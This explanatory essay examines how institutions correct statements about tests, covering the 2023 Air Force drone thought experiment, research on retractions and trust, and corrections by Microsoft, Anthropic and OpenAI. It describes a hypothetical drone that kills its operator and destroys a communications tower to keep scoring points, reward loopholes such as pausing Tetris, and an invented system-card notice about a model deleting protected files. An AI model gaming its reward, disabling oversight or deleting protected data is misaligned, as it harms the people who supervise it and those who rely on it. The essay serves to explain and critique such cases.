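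Legal access would achieve less in AI than in aviation unless AI developers also kept better records. Regulators require airliners to carry recorders that survive a crash and store specified measurements. The transcripts that METR and Redwood received had no times for individual actions, and most were missing a little of the agent's activity. The team had to reconstruct the times, and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for only 20 actions. A subpoena can't recover a log that a developer never kept, so a law that created an NTSB for AI would also have to specify what developers must record and how long they must keep it.

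## Taking back a statement about a test: the Air Force drone story, 2023

In 2023 the US Air Force had to take back an account of a drone test, saying the test had never happened. The denial is probably true, but the Air Force published nothing that would let anyone check it.

### The talk and the first reports

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and commanded a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the service tests advanced drones. In May 2023 he spoke at a conference on air combat at the London headquarters of the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body. Robinson and Bridgewater, two editors at the society, wrote up his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

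In their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike, but the drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

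The story is a clear example of reward hacking, and Hamilton used it to argue that nobody should discuss military AI without discussing ethics. But he told it as something that had happened, beginning "We were training it in simulation", and the society's editors called it a test.

The summary drew little attention until about 1 June, when people began sharing extracts on Twitter. DroneXL (2023) reported that day that the drone had turned on its operator "in a recent US military simulation". Retellings soon made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Robinson and Bridgewater had written that one simulated test "saw an AI-enabled drone tasked" with the mission. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported Hamilton as saying that "he saw a simulated test", which would make him an eyewitness.

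News sites handled the correction differently. Vice revised *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* three times in eleven hours and listed each change with its time. The editors first put quotation marks around "Kills" to show that nobody had died, then added the Air Force's denial, and finally added Hamilton's correction. The military news site Task & Purpose also updated its story on 2 June, but kept the headline, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, and put the denial near the end. A copy of the society's summary on Readwise, a service for saving articles, has no correction.

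### The explanations compared

The Air Force first denied the story on the evening of Thursday 1 June, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The society added a note to its summary the next day, and UAS Vision's *USAF Official ‘Misspoke’ About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test* reprints the note in full. The Air Force commented again for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, published on 14 June 2023.

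| Date | Speaker | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Hamilton, in the society's summary | "We were training it in simulation" | His side ran a test |
| Before the correction | The society, to Vice | "simulated test" | The test took place on a computer |
| 1–2 June | Ann Stefanek, Air Force spokesperson | "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal" | Others misunderstood him |
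| 1–2 June | Stefanek | "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" | Nobody ran anything |
| 2 June | Hamilton, through the society | He "mis-spoke" about a thought experiment "from outside the military" | He made the mistake |
| By 14 June | Air Force spokesperson | "inaccurate reporting" | The press made the mistake |

In all of these explanations the test never happened, but they differ on what went wrong. The claim that others took Hamilton out of context is weak, because the society quoted him at length and explained that he was warning about the hazards of autonomous weapons. "Anecdotal" is also an odd word for an imaginary event, since an anecdote is usually about something that happened.

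Hamilton's own explanation is better because he accepted responsibility. But people who misspeak usually get a word or a number wrong, and Hamilton told a two-stage story in which "we" were the trainers throughout. Perhaps he had used the example in so many talks that he slipped into telling it as his own experience. That would be an ordinary mistake, but neither he nor the Air Force has described how it happened.

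The later complaint about inaccurate reporting was unfair to the press. Most reporters repeated what the society had published, and when Vice asked, the society confirmed that Hamilton had been describing a simulated test. Some coverage was sensational, but the Air Force's own officer made the central error.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging military capabilities, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was an example of the Defense Department taking safety seriously by working through hypothetical problems. But Hamilton had said that it came from outside the military. Both accounts could be true if Pentagon staff had discussed an outsider's idea, though nobody has said that they did.

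### "A plausible outcome"

Hamilton also said in his correction that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not have to run it to know that "this is a plausible outcome". That remark made the story harder to dispel. Stratton and Kehrt later pointed out, in an investigation for the military news site The War Horse, that his comments did not rule out the scenario.

Other specialists found the scenario less plausible than Hamilton did. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written books on military AI, said that systems trained on rewards often do surprising things, usually because they take an instruction too literally or find a loophole in the scoring, and rarely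 because they understand their situation and turn on a controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

Scharre's distinction matters less than it may seem, because a drone could attack its operator through this kind of loophole without understanding what an operator is. But it could do so in a simulation only if the programmers had made the operator and the tower destructible and had let the drone fire without permission, even though the point of the exercise was that it needed permission. The War Zone asked in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* why the programmers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces rather than make such attacks impossible.

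So Hamilton was right that a badly designed system might behave this way, but he was the Air Force's head of AI testing, and he told the public that no test was needed to know this. It would have been more useful to say which real results made him think the outcome plausible.

### What the walk-back settled

The only known source of the story has withdrawn it, and his employer has denied it. In the three and a half years since, no document or witness has emerged to show that such a test took place. That is enough reason to stop citing the story as evidence of what military AI has done.

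The denial has less support. Air Force headquarters issued it within hours of the press reports, without saying whom it had asked or which records it had searched. The War Zone wondered how much the headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, which might have been run entirely on a computer. Its reporter had asked Hamilton's test wing and had not heard back. The wing told another reporter that Hamilton was unavailable for comment, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

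The origin of the thought experiment is also unknown. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where outside the military it came from. The British fact-checkers also said they could not verify which simulations the Air Force or organisations it works with may have run. The denials covered only the Air Force, so a contractor or university could have run a small simulation of this kind, and Hamilton could have heard about it.

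Full Fact concluded there was no evidence that the incident had occurred as first described. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, went further and rated the claim "False" (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*), based on Hamilton's correction and Stefanek's statement to Business Insider. Stefanek did not reply to PolitiFact. The rating is probably right, but Full Fact's wording better describes what anyone outside the Air Force knew.

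Neither Hamilton nor the Air Force seems to have added anything of substance since June 2023. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduces an interview with Hamilton for the Air Force's magazine by discussing how films and social media distort people's ideas of AI, but does not mention the drone story. In an episode of Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, Hamilton discussed a "Hollywood Bias" that makes AI seem scarier than it is. The museum's summary describes AI as software that must follow very narrow rules set by humans. That is hard to reconcile with the society's summary of his London talk, in which he warned that AI "creates highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal".

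He may have returned to the subject more recently. Davies interviewed him after he had left the Air Force, and the episode, *Will AI replace fighter pilots*, has an eight-minute chapter called "Thought Exercise Presentation". The chapter list does not connect this chapter to the London talk.

### How much a denial should change a reader's mind

An organisation's denial is evidence against a story, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the organisation would have been to issue the same denial if the story were true.

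Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the test happened. The reader thinks the Air Force would deny the story 95 per cent of the time if there had been no test, and 70 per cent of the time if there had been one. The second figure is high because the service might want to avoid embarrassment, or its press office might not know about the test. Out of 200 such stories, half of them true, the Air Force would deny 70 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones. Of the 165 denied stories, 70 would be true, or 42 per cent, so the denial lowers the reader's belief only from 50 per cent to 42 per cent.

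Suppose instead that the Air Force backs its denial with evidence, such as a signed statement from whoever devised the thought experiment and a list of the simulations run at Eglin. Because this evidence would be hard to fake, the reader thinks the Air Force could produce it in 95 per cent of cases where there had been no test, but in only 5 per cent of cases where there had been one. Out of 100 true stories and 100 false ones, it would produce such a denial for 5 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones, so the reader's belief that the test took place falls to 5 per cent.

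Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. If the Air Force published evidence in 57 per cent of cases without a test and 3 per cent of cases with one, the answer would still be 5 per cent.

The same invented percentages have different effects on readers who start with different beliefs:

| Belief before the denial | After a bare denial | After a denial with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 17% |
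| 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.6% |

The reader in the top row already distrusts the military, and a bare denial barely changes that reader's opinion. In practice it might have no effect, because someone who distrusts the Air Force would expect it to deny a true story as often as a false one. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that for people who do not trust the military with AI, Hamilton's story confirmed their worst fears and the retraction "didn't matter".

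The lack of evidence since 2023 should further lower the reader's belief that a real test took place, by an amount that depends on how likely such a test was to leak. If half of all such tests would have leaked by now, a reader who put the probability at 42 per cent should lower it to 27. If only 5 per cent would have leaked, the reader should still be at 41. A small simulation on a military computer might well stay secret, so the silence is weaker evidence than it would be for an accident with witnesses.

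A 50 per cent chance that the story was true is too high a starting estimate, because the simulation it described had a strange design and the specialists DefenseScoop interviewed had doubted it from the start. A reader who started at 10 per cent could reasonably treat the matter as closed after the denial alone. Institutions need evidence mainly to persuade readers who started with a higher estimate.

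### Apology, denial and "no comment"

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied whether an accused person regains more trust by apologising or by denying the accusation. They defined an apology as a statement that accepts responsibility and expresses regret, and a denial as one that declares the allegation untrue. In two experiments, an apology repaired trust better when the accusation was about competence, while a denial worked better when it was about integrity.

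Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single act. Even a skilled person sometimes performs badly, so one mistake is weak evidence of inability, and apologizing for it does little damage and suggests that the person will do better. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so one admitted act of dishonesty seems to reveal someone's character. In their example, someone who hits one home run is still a home-run hitter after striking out, but someone who embezzles once remains an embezzler.

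The drone story involved both kinds of accusation. Hamilton admitted that he had been careless in his talk, which was a failure of competence. The Air Force denied the accusation against its integrity, that it had run an alarming test and was now hiding it. The research would support both the admission and the denial, but not the later complaint about inaccurate reporting, which partly took back Hamilton's admission.

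The advice to deny failures of integrity is risky if the accusation is true. Kim and colleagues also found that trust recovered better when an apology was followed by evidence of guilt, or a denial by evidence of innocence. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, argue that many experiments make denial look better than it is because they stop before anyone establishes who was responsible. In real life, an investigation may later find the company responsible, and the company then has a false denial to explain as well, as Microsoft did after its denial about the Bing tests.

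In an experiment reported in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis asked people about a company accused of corruption. They found that denial repaired trust better than apology, even when the evidence against the company was strong. This does not necessarily contradict Coombs and colleagues, since people may still give a company some benefit of the doubt until an official body has ruled. But a communications office that looks only at short-term trust could cite the experiment to justify a false denial.

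Refusing to comment does badly in both cases. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues tested this in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries (*Silence Speaks Volumes*, 2007). Declining to comment neither disputes guilt, as a denial does, nor promises improvement, as an apology does. The Air Force avoided this at first by answering quickly, but it replied with one sentence when DefenseScoop asked for more information and an interview with Hamilton.

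Kim and colleagues studied people who had had little previous contact with each other. Most readers already have an opinion of the US military, so these laboratory results may not predict how those readers will respond.

### Why people go on believing a retracted story

People often continue to rely on a claim after learning that it was false. Psychologists call this the "continued influence effect". In a well-known 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

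Two reviews give very different estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after they read a correction. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. People who had read a false claim and then a correction believed the claim more than people who had never read it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is a large difference. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of only 0.05, measured as a correlation, which accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs.

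The two teams selected different studies, and the true figure for a news story could lie anywhere between their estimates. Both estimates may understate the problem outside the laboratory, where many people see the original story but never the correction. Task & Purpose kept its headline, so someone who read only that would not know the story had been corrected.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, as Hamilton's did. They worked less well when that source was credible or when people had heard the claim several times, and both were true here. Coherent corrections also worked better, and the Air Force weakened its own by offering several explanations of the mistake.

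Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that "it was a thought experiment" was a better correction than "it did not happen", because readers learned where the story came from. The explanation was still incomplete, since nobody named the person who devised the thought experiment or described how it had come to be presented as a test.

### What a sound walk-back contains

An institution that takes back a statement about a test should begin by quoting the original words. Readers need to see exactly what it is withdrawing, especially if many of them know the statement only from a headline. The Royal Aeronautical Society did this well by keeping Hamilton's quotations in its summary and adding a dated note, so anyone can compare the two.

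A correction should then identify the source of the error. Hamilton could have named the author of the thought experiment, or said that he no longer remembered where he had heard it. He could also have published his slides or notes from the talk, which would have taken almost no effort. If they described the drone as hypothetical, they would have been good evidence that he had misspoken.

A useful denial also states which office searched, which records it checked, what period they cover, and whether the search included contractors. A press office usually doesn't have time for this on the first evening. The Air Force could have said on 1 June that Hamilton's superiors knew of no such test and that Eglin was checking its records, then published the result a week later. Some records would be classified, but the Air Force could have said it had searched them without publishing their contents.

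A full correction along these lines might run to a few sentences. The following one is invented:

> On 24 May an officer of this command said that "we" had trained a drone that attacked its operator in simulation. We ran no such simulation. The officer was retelling an example from a 2021 university seminar, and we have published his notes. The test wing searched its records of simulations since 2019, including those run by contractors, and found none in which a drone could attack its operator. In 14 of those simulations, a drone did break a rule its trainers had set, and we have attached a summary.

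The last sentence covers what real tests did show, which the Air Force left out even though it had plenty of work to describe. Hamilton was involved in Project Venom, a plan to put autonomous flying software into six F-16 fighters. The Air Force expected to spend about $120 million on it over five years. On 25 July 2023, less than two months after the denial, AI flew the service's experimental XQ-58A Valkyrie drone for the first time. The following May, an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, through manoeuvres at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

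Shanahan thought the Air Force had missed an opportunity. He wanted it to let Hamilton answer questions from 20 defence reporters and explain how the military tests AI. The Air Force had a stronger duty to answer this story in detail than it would have with an ordinary online rumour, because the story came from its own head of AI testing, speaking in public about his field. A press office cannot open its test records for every rumour, and doing so might encourage people to invent more.

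Such an answer would also have been more informative than the flights the Air Force chose to publicise. Kendall's ride showed that AI can fly a fighter jet, but not what the software had done wrong during its development. According to the description of Davies's interview, militaries test AI through millions of simulations. In that many runs, some systems will almost certainly have found strategies their trainers did not intend. A short account of two or three real cases would have given the public true examples to remember instead of the story about a drone killing its operator.

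## Correcting a published finding and keeping the original readable

Managers who find a mistake in a published test result may fear that an open correction will make people doubt everything else they have published. Quietly replacing the text avoids the embarrassment but leaves readers unable to find out what the mistake was. Scientific journals have dealt with this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how a correction affects the people who made the mistake.

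### What a retraction costs a scientist

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used the Web of Science, a database of scientific articles, to measure whether scientists cite an author's other work less after one paper is retracted. A drop in citations presumably means they have lost some trust in the author.

Citations to old papers usually decline anyway, so comparing citations before and after a retraction would not isolate its effect. Instead, the study matched each earlier paper by an author with a retraction to two papers from the same field and year that had gathered citations at almost the same pace until the retraction. One was cited slightly more and the other slightly less, and together they showed what would probably have happened without the retraction.

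The main analysis covered 667 retractions and 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors. When someone else reported the error, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year. The loss grew from 4.7 per cent in the first two years to 12.5 per cent after five years or more. When the authors reported the error themselves, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss. The retracted paper lost more than 80 per cent of its citations whoever reported the error.

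The average author had about 26 earlier papers. A 6.9 per cent loss of citations to these papers came to 2.36 citations a year in total, nearly as many as the 2.88 that the average retracted paper lost.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, matched authors instead of papers, comparing 376 researchers at American medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published a neighbouring article in the same journal issue. They left out earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because scientists may abandon a topic without thinking less of the author. Citations to the first group's remaining earlier papers fell by about 10 per cent relative to the second group's.

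Citations to a scientist's work fell by 17.6 per cent after a retraction for misconduct and by 8.2 per cent after a retraction for an honest mistake, such as using a contaminated sample. Eminent scientists lost more than others only after misconduct, when citations to their work fell by almost 20 per cent. The statistical evidence for this last comparison is weaker because it divides the sample into four small groups.

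Blame also falls unevenly within a team. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) compared co-authors of the same retracted paper. According to Azoulay and colleagues, it found that senior authors mostly escaped unscathed, while their junior colleagues often suffered severely. If the same happens at an AI company, a junior engineer who notices a wrong figure in a system card has more to lose by mentioning it than the manager who approved the card.

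### Whether owning up makes the difference

Lu and colleagues accept that scientists who report their own errors may have made more innocent ones to begin with. Authors themselves reported only 312 (21.9 per cent) of the 1,423 retractions in the database. Someone who mixed up two samples can admit it more easily than someone who invented data. Matching papers by their past citations removes differences in fame, but not in what went wrong.

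The figures from Azoulay and colleagues allow a rough check on whether self-reporters did better only because their mistakes were honest. If so, they should have lost about 8 per cent of their citations, like other scientists who had made honest mistakes. They lost roughly nothing, which suggests that reporting their own mistakes helped. But this compares medical researchers in one country with scientists in every field, and self-reporters may have made the mildest of the honest mistakes.

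Lyon's *Forgive and forget* describes interviews with 14 authors who had retracted papers over honest mistakes. They reported no bad consequences. Most had wanted only to correct the paper, but the journal had decided to retract it. The result is encouraging, but scientists whose careers had suffered may have been less willing to talk.

Azoulay and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a reader's trust should change. Let *p* be the reader's estimate, before the retraction, of the chance that a scientist is reliable. Let *α* be the number of times more often unreliable scientists have papers retracted than reliable ones do. After one retraction, the estimate should be

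*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*]

A reader who was 80 per cent confident should drop to 67 per cent if *α* is 2, and to 40 per cent if *α* is 6. An honest mistake has a lower *α* than fraud, because reliable people make honest mistakes too.

The model assumes that *α* is never below 1, which is sensible for retractions but may be wrong for corrections that an organisation makes itself. Suppose a careful laboratory publishes five errors a year and corrects 90 per cent of them before anyone else notices, while a careless one publishes ten and corrects 20 per cent. Outsiders find the rest. The careful laboratory then makes 4.5 self-corrections a year and the careless one makes 2, so *α* for a self-correction is 2 ÷ 4.5, or 0.44. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that a laboratory was careful should be 69 per cent confident after seeing it correct itself. Outsiders expose 0.5 errors a year at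 the careful laboratory and 8 at the careless one, so *α* for an exposed error is 16, and seeing one should lower the reader's confidence from 50 to 6 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same error could raise or lower trust depending on who reports it. The effect depends on readers knowing that careful organisations correct themselves more often. Many scientists probably know this about their own field.

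### What corrections do to readers of the news

People reading the news may not reason this way. For *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed. In one post, CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The story resembled a real one that CBC and the New York Times had retracted.

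The researchers then showed each person one of five further sets of posts, chosen at random. In one set, CBC retracted the story and admitted that its reporting had not met its standards. In another, an outside critic asked why news organisations had trusted such an unreliable source. Two sets contained both messages, in different orders, and the last contained neither. The table shows changes relative to people who saw neither message, on scales from 1 to 4.

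| Message | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The critic's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, critic first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Only 19.0 per cent of people who saw the retraction thought the claim was accurate, compared with 63.3 per cent of those who saw neither message. The loss of trust was small, about an eighth of the gain in accuracy, and was greatest among people who trusted the media most at the start.

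In this experiment, a confession lowered trust by 0.11 points compared with complete silence, a comparison that most of the self-disclosure experiments described earlier did not make. An unanswered critic lowered trust by only 0.06 points, but this critic just asked a question. A critic who proved the story false would probably have done more damage, which Freitag and colleagues did not test. The smaller loss might therefore mislead an editor who cared only about trust into staying quiet and letting critics complain.

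Getting its message out first did not help CBC either. Trust fell by about the same amount whichever message people saw first, whereas in most of the experiments on "stealing thunder", going first helped.

Part of the loss of trust may come from people's dislike of learning that something they believed was wrong, rather than from the admission of a mistake. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, who trusted the news less after reading journalists' corrections of false political claims, even though the errors were not the journalists' own. PsyPost describes another study with a similar result, whose researchers suggest that more detail might reduce the distrust.

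### How far the two sets of findings agree

Both bodies of research suggest that news of an error usually reduces trust somewhat in the person who made it. Their findings appear to conflict on whether reporting the error oneself helps, and at least three differences between the studies could explain this.

Scientists choose what to cite over many years, and they often know how an error came to light. The Americans in the Twitter experiment saw one message about CBC, a broadcaster unfamiliar to them, and rated it within minutes. They could not learn whether CBC corrected itself more often than its rivals, so they had no basis for judging it the way scientists judge a careful laboratory.

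The studies also made different comparisons. Lu and colleagues compared authors who reported their own errors with authors whose errors someone else reported, so the errors became public in both groups. Freitag and colleagues mainly compared readers who heard about an error with readers who never did. Readers can easily trust a source less after it corrects an error than if they had never heard of the error, yet more than if someone else had exposed it.

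The Twitter experiment used random assignment, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the citation studies, but only for small changes in opinion just after one message. The citation studies measure something that matters to a career, but the researchers who reported their own errors may have made milder ones.

An AI developer should therefore expect to lose a little of the general public's trust when it openly corrects a finding. If the correction is honest and prompt, it may lose no trust among researchers and officials who follow the company for years. Many more readers will also have the facts right, which is the purpose of publishing safety reports.

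### Forms of correction and what happens to the old text

Journals use different kinds of notice depending on how much of a paper is wrong and how sure the editors are. The table also includes the format that software companies use for documents they revise often.

| Form | When editors use it | What happens to the old text |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum | A limited error leaves the main finding standing | The journal publishes a linked notice. It often corrects the online article too, and the old wording may then survive only in the notice |
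| Expression of concern | There are serious doubts, but nobody has settled them | The text stays as it was, with a warning attached |
| Retraction | The findings are unreliable, through misconduct or honest error | The paper normally stays readable, with "retracted" marked on it |
| Retraction with replacement | An honest error changes the results, but the authors can repair the paper | The journal marks the old version as retracted and publishes a corrected one linked to it |
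| Versioned document with a change log | The publisher expects to revise the document | Each version should stay available under its own number, with a dated list of changes |

An expression of concern suits an organisation that has found a problem but does not yet know how serious it is. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached one to a well-known paper that had found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, reported that the authors had found inconsistencies in their data and had said that a new analysis supported the original findings. Readers got the warning without having to wait for agreement on the analysis. AI developers could attach a similar notice to a test result while they recheck it.

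The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added retraction with replacement to its guidelines in December 2016, according to Lyon, and journals such as *JAMA* adopted it to encourage openness about honest mistakes. It would suit a system card with a fault that affects most of its tests, because a developer can hardly retract the card without replacing it while people are still using the model.

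If a company replaces the original file and keeps only a change log, readers have to trust that the log is complete. A log can also make an important change hard to notice by listing it among trivial ones. Anthropic's June 2026 log for its Claude system card listed American spellings alongside changes to the model's safeguards.

Even a clear retraction doesn't stop people from using a paper. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations by more than half, but retracted papers still received about two a year. Earlier studies cited by Lu and colleagues suggest that at least half of such citations accept the original claims. Software can also repeat retracted claims. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised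 caution in only three.

Chan (2017), in *Countering False Beliefs*, treats the basic purpose of a retraction as signalling that a finding is no longer valid. The signal has to appear wherever people or their software will come across the finding, so a notice on a separate page is not enough.

### Microsoft's explanation of the 2023 email breach

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers had a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that let users into their accounts, so they could forge passes. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in June and alerted Microsoft.

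Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, a blog post of 6 September 2023, gave a detailed account of how the hackers had got the key. According to the post, a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and its software had saved a copy of the computer's memory, known as a "crash dump". Because of a fault, this copy contained the key. Staff then moved the copy to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account they had taken over.

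Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this route the "most probable" one. But it stated as fact that the key had been in the crash dump and announced that its technical investigation had concluded.

The investigation had continued, and Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) made public what happened in between. The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government.

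Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material". In November it acknowledged that the post was inaccurate and said it intended to publish an update in the near future. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations about an update would reveal confidential legal advice, and that it would decide after the investigation ended. On 5 March, after more questions, it again promised an update in the "near future", and it published one a week later.

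Customers who had read the September post thought Microsoft had found out how the key was lost and fixed the problem, and some of them were governments deciding how much to rely on its services. Microsoft could argue that the errors in the post were immaterial because the number of victims had not changed and customers did not need to do anything differently. But the Board pointed out that losing a key by an unknown route is far more serious than losing it by a known one, because nobody can be sure the company has closed the route.

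Waiting for the investigation to end was also a poor reason for delay, because Microsoft had already told the public that it was over. A single sentence in the autumn would have been enough: "We have not found the crash dump described below, and we are still investigating." The Board made the delay one of its seven reasons for judging Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and the correction drew much more attention than the mistake had.

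Microsoft put a dated addendum at the top of the page and left the September text underneath, which was good for the record because anyone can compare the two. The wording was less good, because the addendum opens with the company's commitment to transparency and a list of what had not changed before Microsoft admits that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft also did not say when it had learned this.

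It also did not mark the passages that were wrong. A list of repairs near the bottom of the page still includes fixing the fault "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps", although, according to the addendum, that fault had no effect on whether the key was there. Someone who arrives at the list from a search engine could easily miss the correction.

TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, a news article based on the September post, now includes a note about the addendum. Editors are less likely to add such notes after six months, when their reporters have moved on to other stories. The Board's pressure may also be hard to repeat, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

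### Anthropic's corrected figure

Anthropic corrected a smaller error much faster. On 13 November 2025 it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a post about hackers who had used its Claude model to attack roughly thirty organisations. The company believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It wrote that at the peak of the attack the AI had made "thousands of requests per second".

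The next day Anthropic changed the wording to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the first figure was probably hundreds of times too high. In a dated note at the end of the post, Anthropic gives both wordings and calls the change a correction of an error, so readers can see the original without searching an archive. Hugging Face made similarly open edits to its account of the 2026 break-in.

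The note is a good model for correcting a single wrong number, but Anthropic put it at the very end, where many readers will not look, and did not explain how the mistake had happened. The corrected sentence also still describes the speed as impossible for human hackers to match. A few requests per second is too fast for someone typing by hand, but human hackers have used automated tools at that speed for many years. The corrected figure is therefore much weaker evidence that AI had changed the nature of the attack than thousands of requests per second would have been. Anthropic's longer report of the same name also gives the lower rate, yet its summary refers to "physically impossible request rates".

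A correction should cover the conclusions that relied on the wrong figure as well as the figure itself. Here, the correction did not affect the company's more important claim, that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, because that claim did not depend on the speed figure. Critics doubted that claim too, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

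The quick correction helped the right figure spread, though not everywhere. Fortune (2025) used the new wording in a story on 14 November, but a LexisNexis (2025) article still gives the rate as thousands of requests per second.

### OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one of the three invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

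OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap in the proof. It also revised 14 others, mostly to repair a proof or make a statement more precise. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error had affected three papers, and he expected people to find more.

This is very quick for science. Science Chronicle (2025) reports that the median time to retract a COVID-19 paper was 29 days for a preprint, which authors post before peer review, and 139 days for a journal article.

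OpenAI had several advantages. A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so anyone with the right training can find a mistake and show that it is one. The company had also warned readers, in notes published with the collection, that results without a computer-checkable version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). And it withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts, which was hardly embarrassing.

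None of this applies to a wrong figure in a system card. Outsiders can't find the error because they don't have the logs, and the figure may have helped to justify releasing the model. Developers should still copy the way OpenAI traced the error to other papers, because companies often compare a new model with the previous one. A wrong rate in one system card can make the next model look better or worse than it is.

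### A model correction notice for a system card

Azoulay and colleagues found that some journal notices explain the reasons in detail, while others are a single sentence that leaves readers unsure whether the whole paper is wrong or whether anyone cheated. Vague notices are especially bad for honest authors, because readers who get no explanation may suspect misconduct. Scientists lost about twice as many citations after misconduct as after an honest mistake.

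The invented notice below corrects a result from the mock-office test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notice | Correction 1, published 12 May 2026 |
| Document | System card for Model X, version 1.0 (3 March 2026), section 6.2. Version 1.1 replaces it |
| Type | Correction of a result. The other sections are unchanged |
| Original wording | "The model deleted protected documents in 4 of 100 runs, compared with 9 of 100 for its predecessor." |
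| Corrected wording | "The model deleted protected documents in 14 of 100 runs. We are recounting its predecessor's runs." |
| Cause | Our counting program missed files that the model deleted by typing a command. We confirmed this by reading all 100 logs |
| Discovery | An outside researcher questioned the figure on 4 May. We confirmed the error on 6 May |
| Effect on conclusions | We withdraw the claim that Model X deletes protected files less often than its predecessor. Our decision to release the model did not rely on this test |
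| Other documents | The April risk report repeats the wrong figure, and we have corrected it today. We are checking three older system cards that used the same program |
| What users should do | Require a person's approval before the model deletes files |
| Still unknown | The predecessor's true rate. We will publish it by 26 May, or explain the delay |
| Earlier version | Version 1.0 remains on this page, marked "superseded", with its original checksum |
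| Contact | The head of the evaluations team, by name, with an address for questions |

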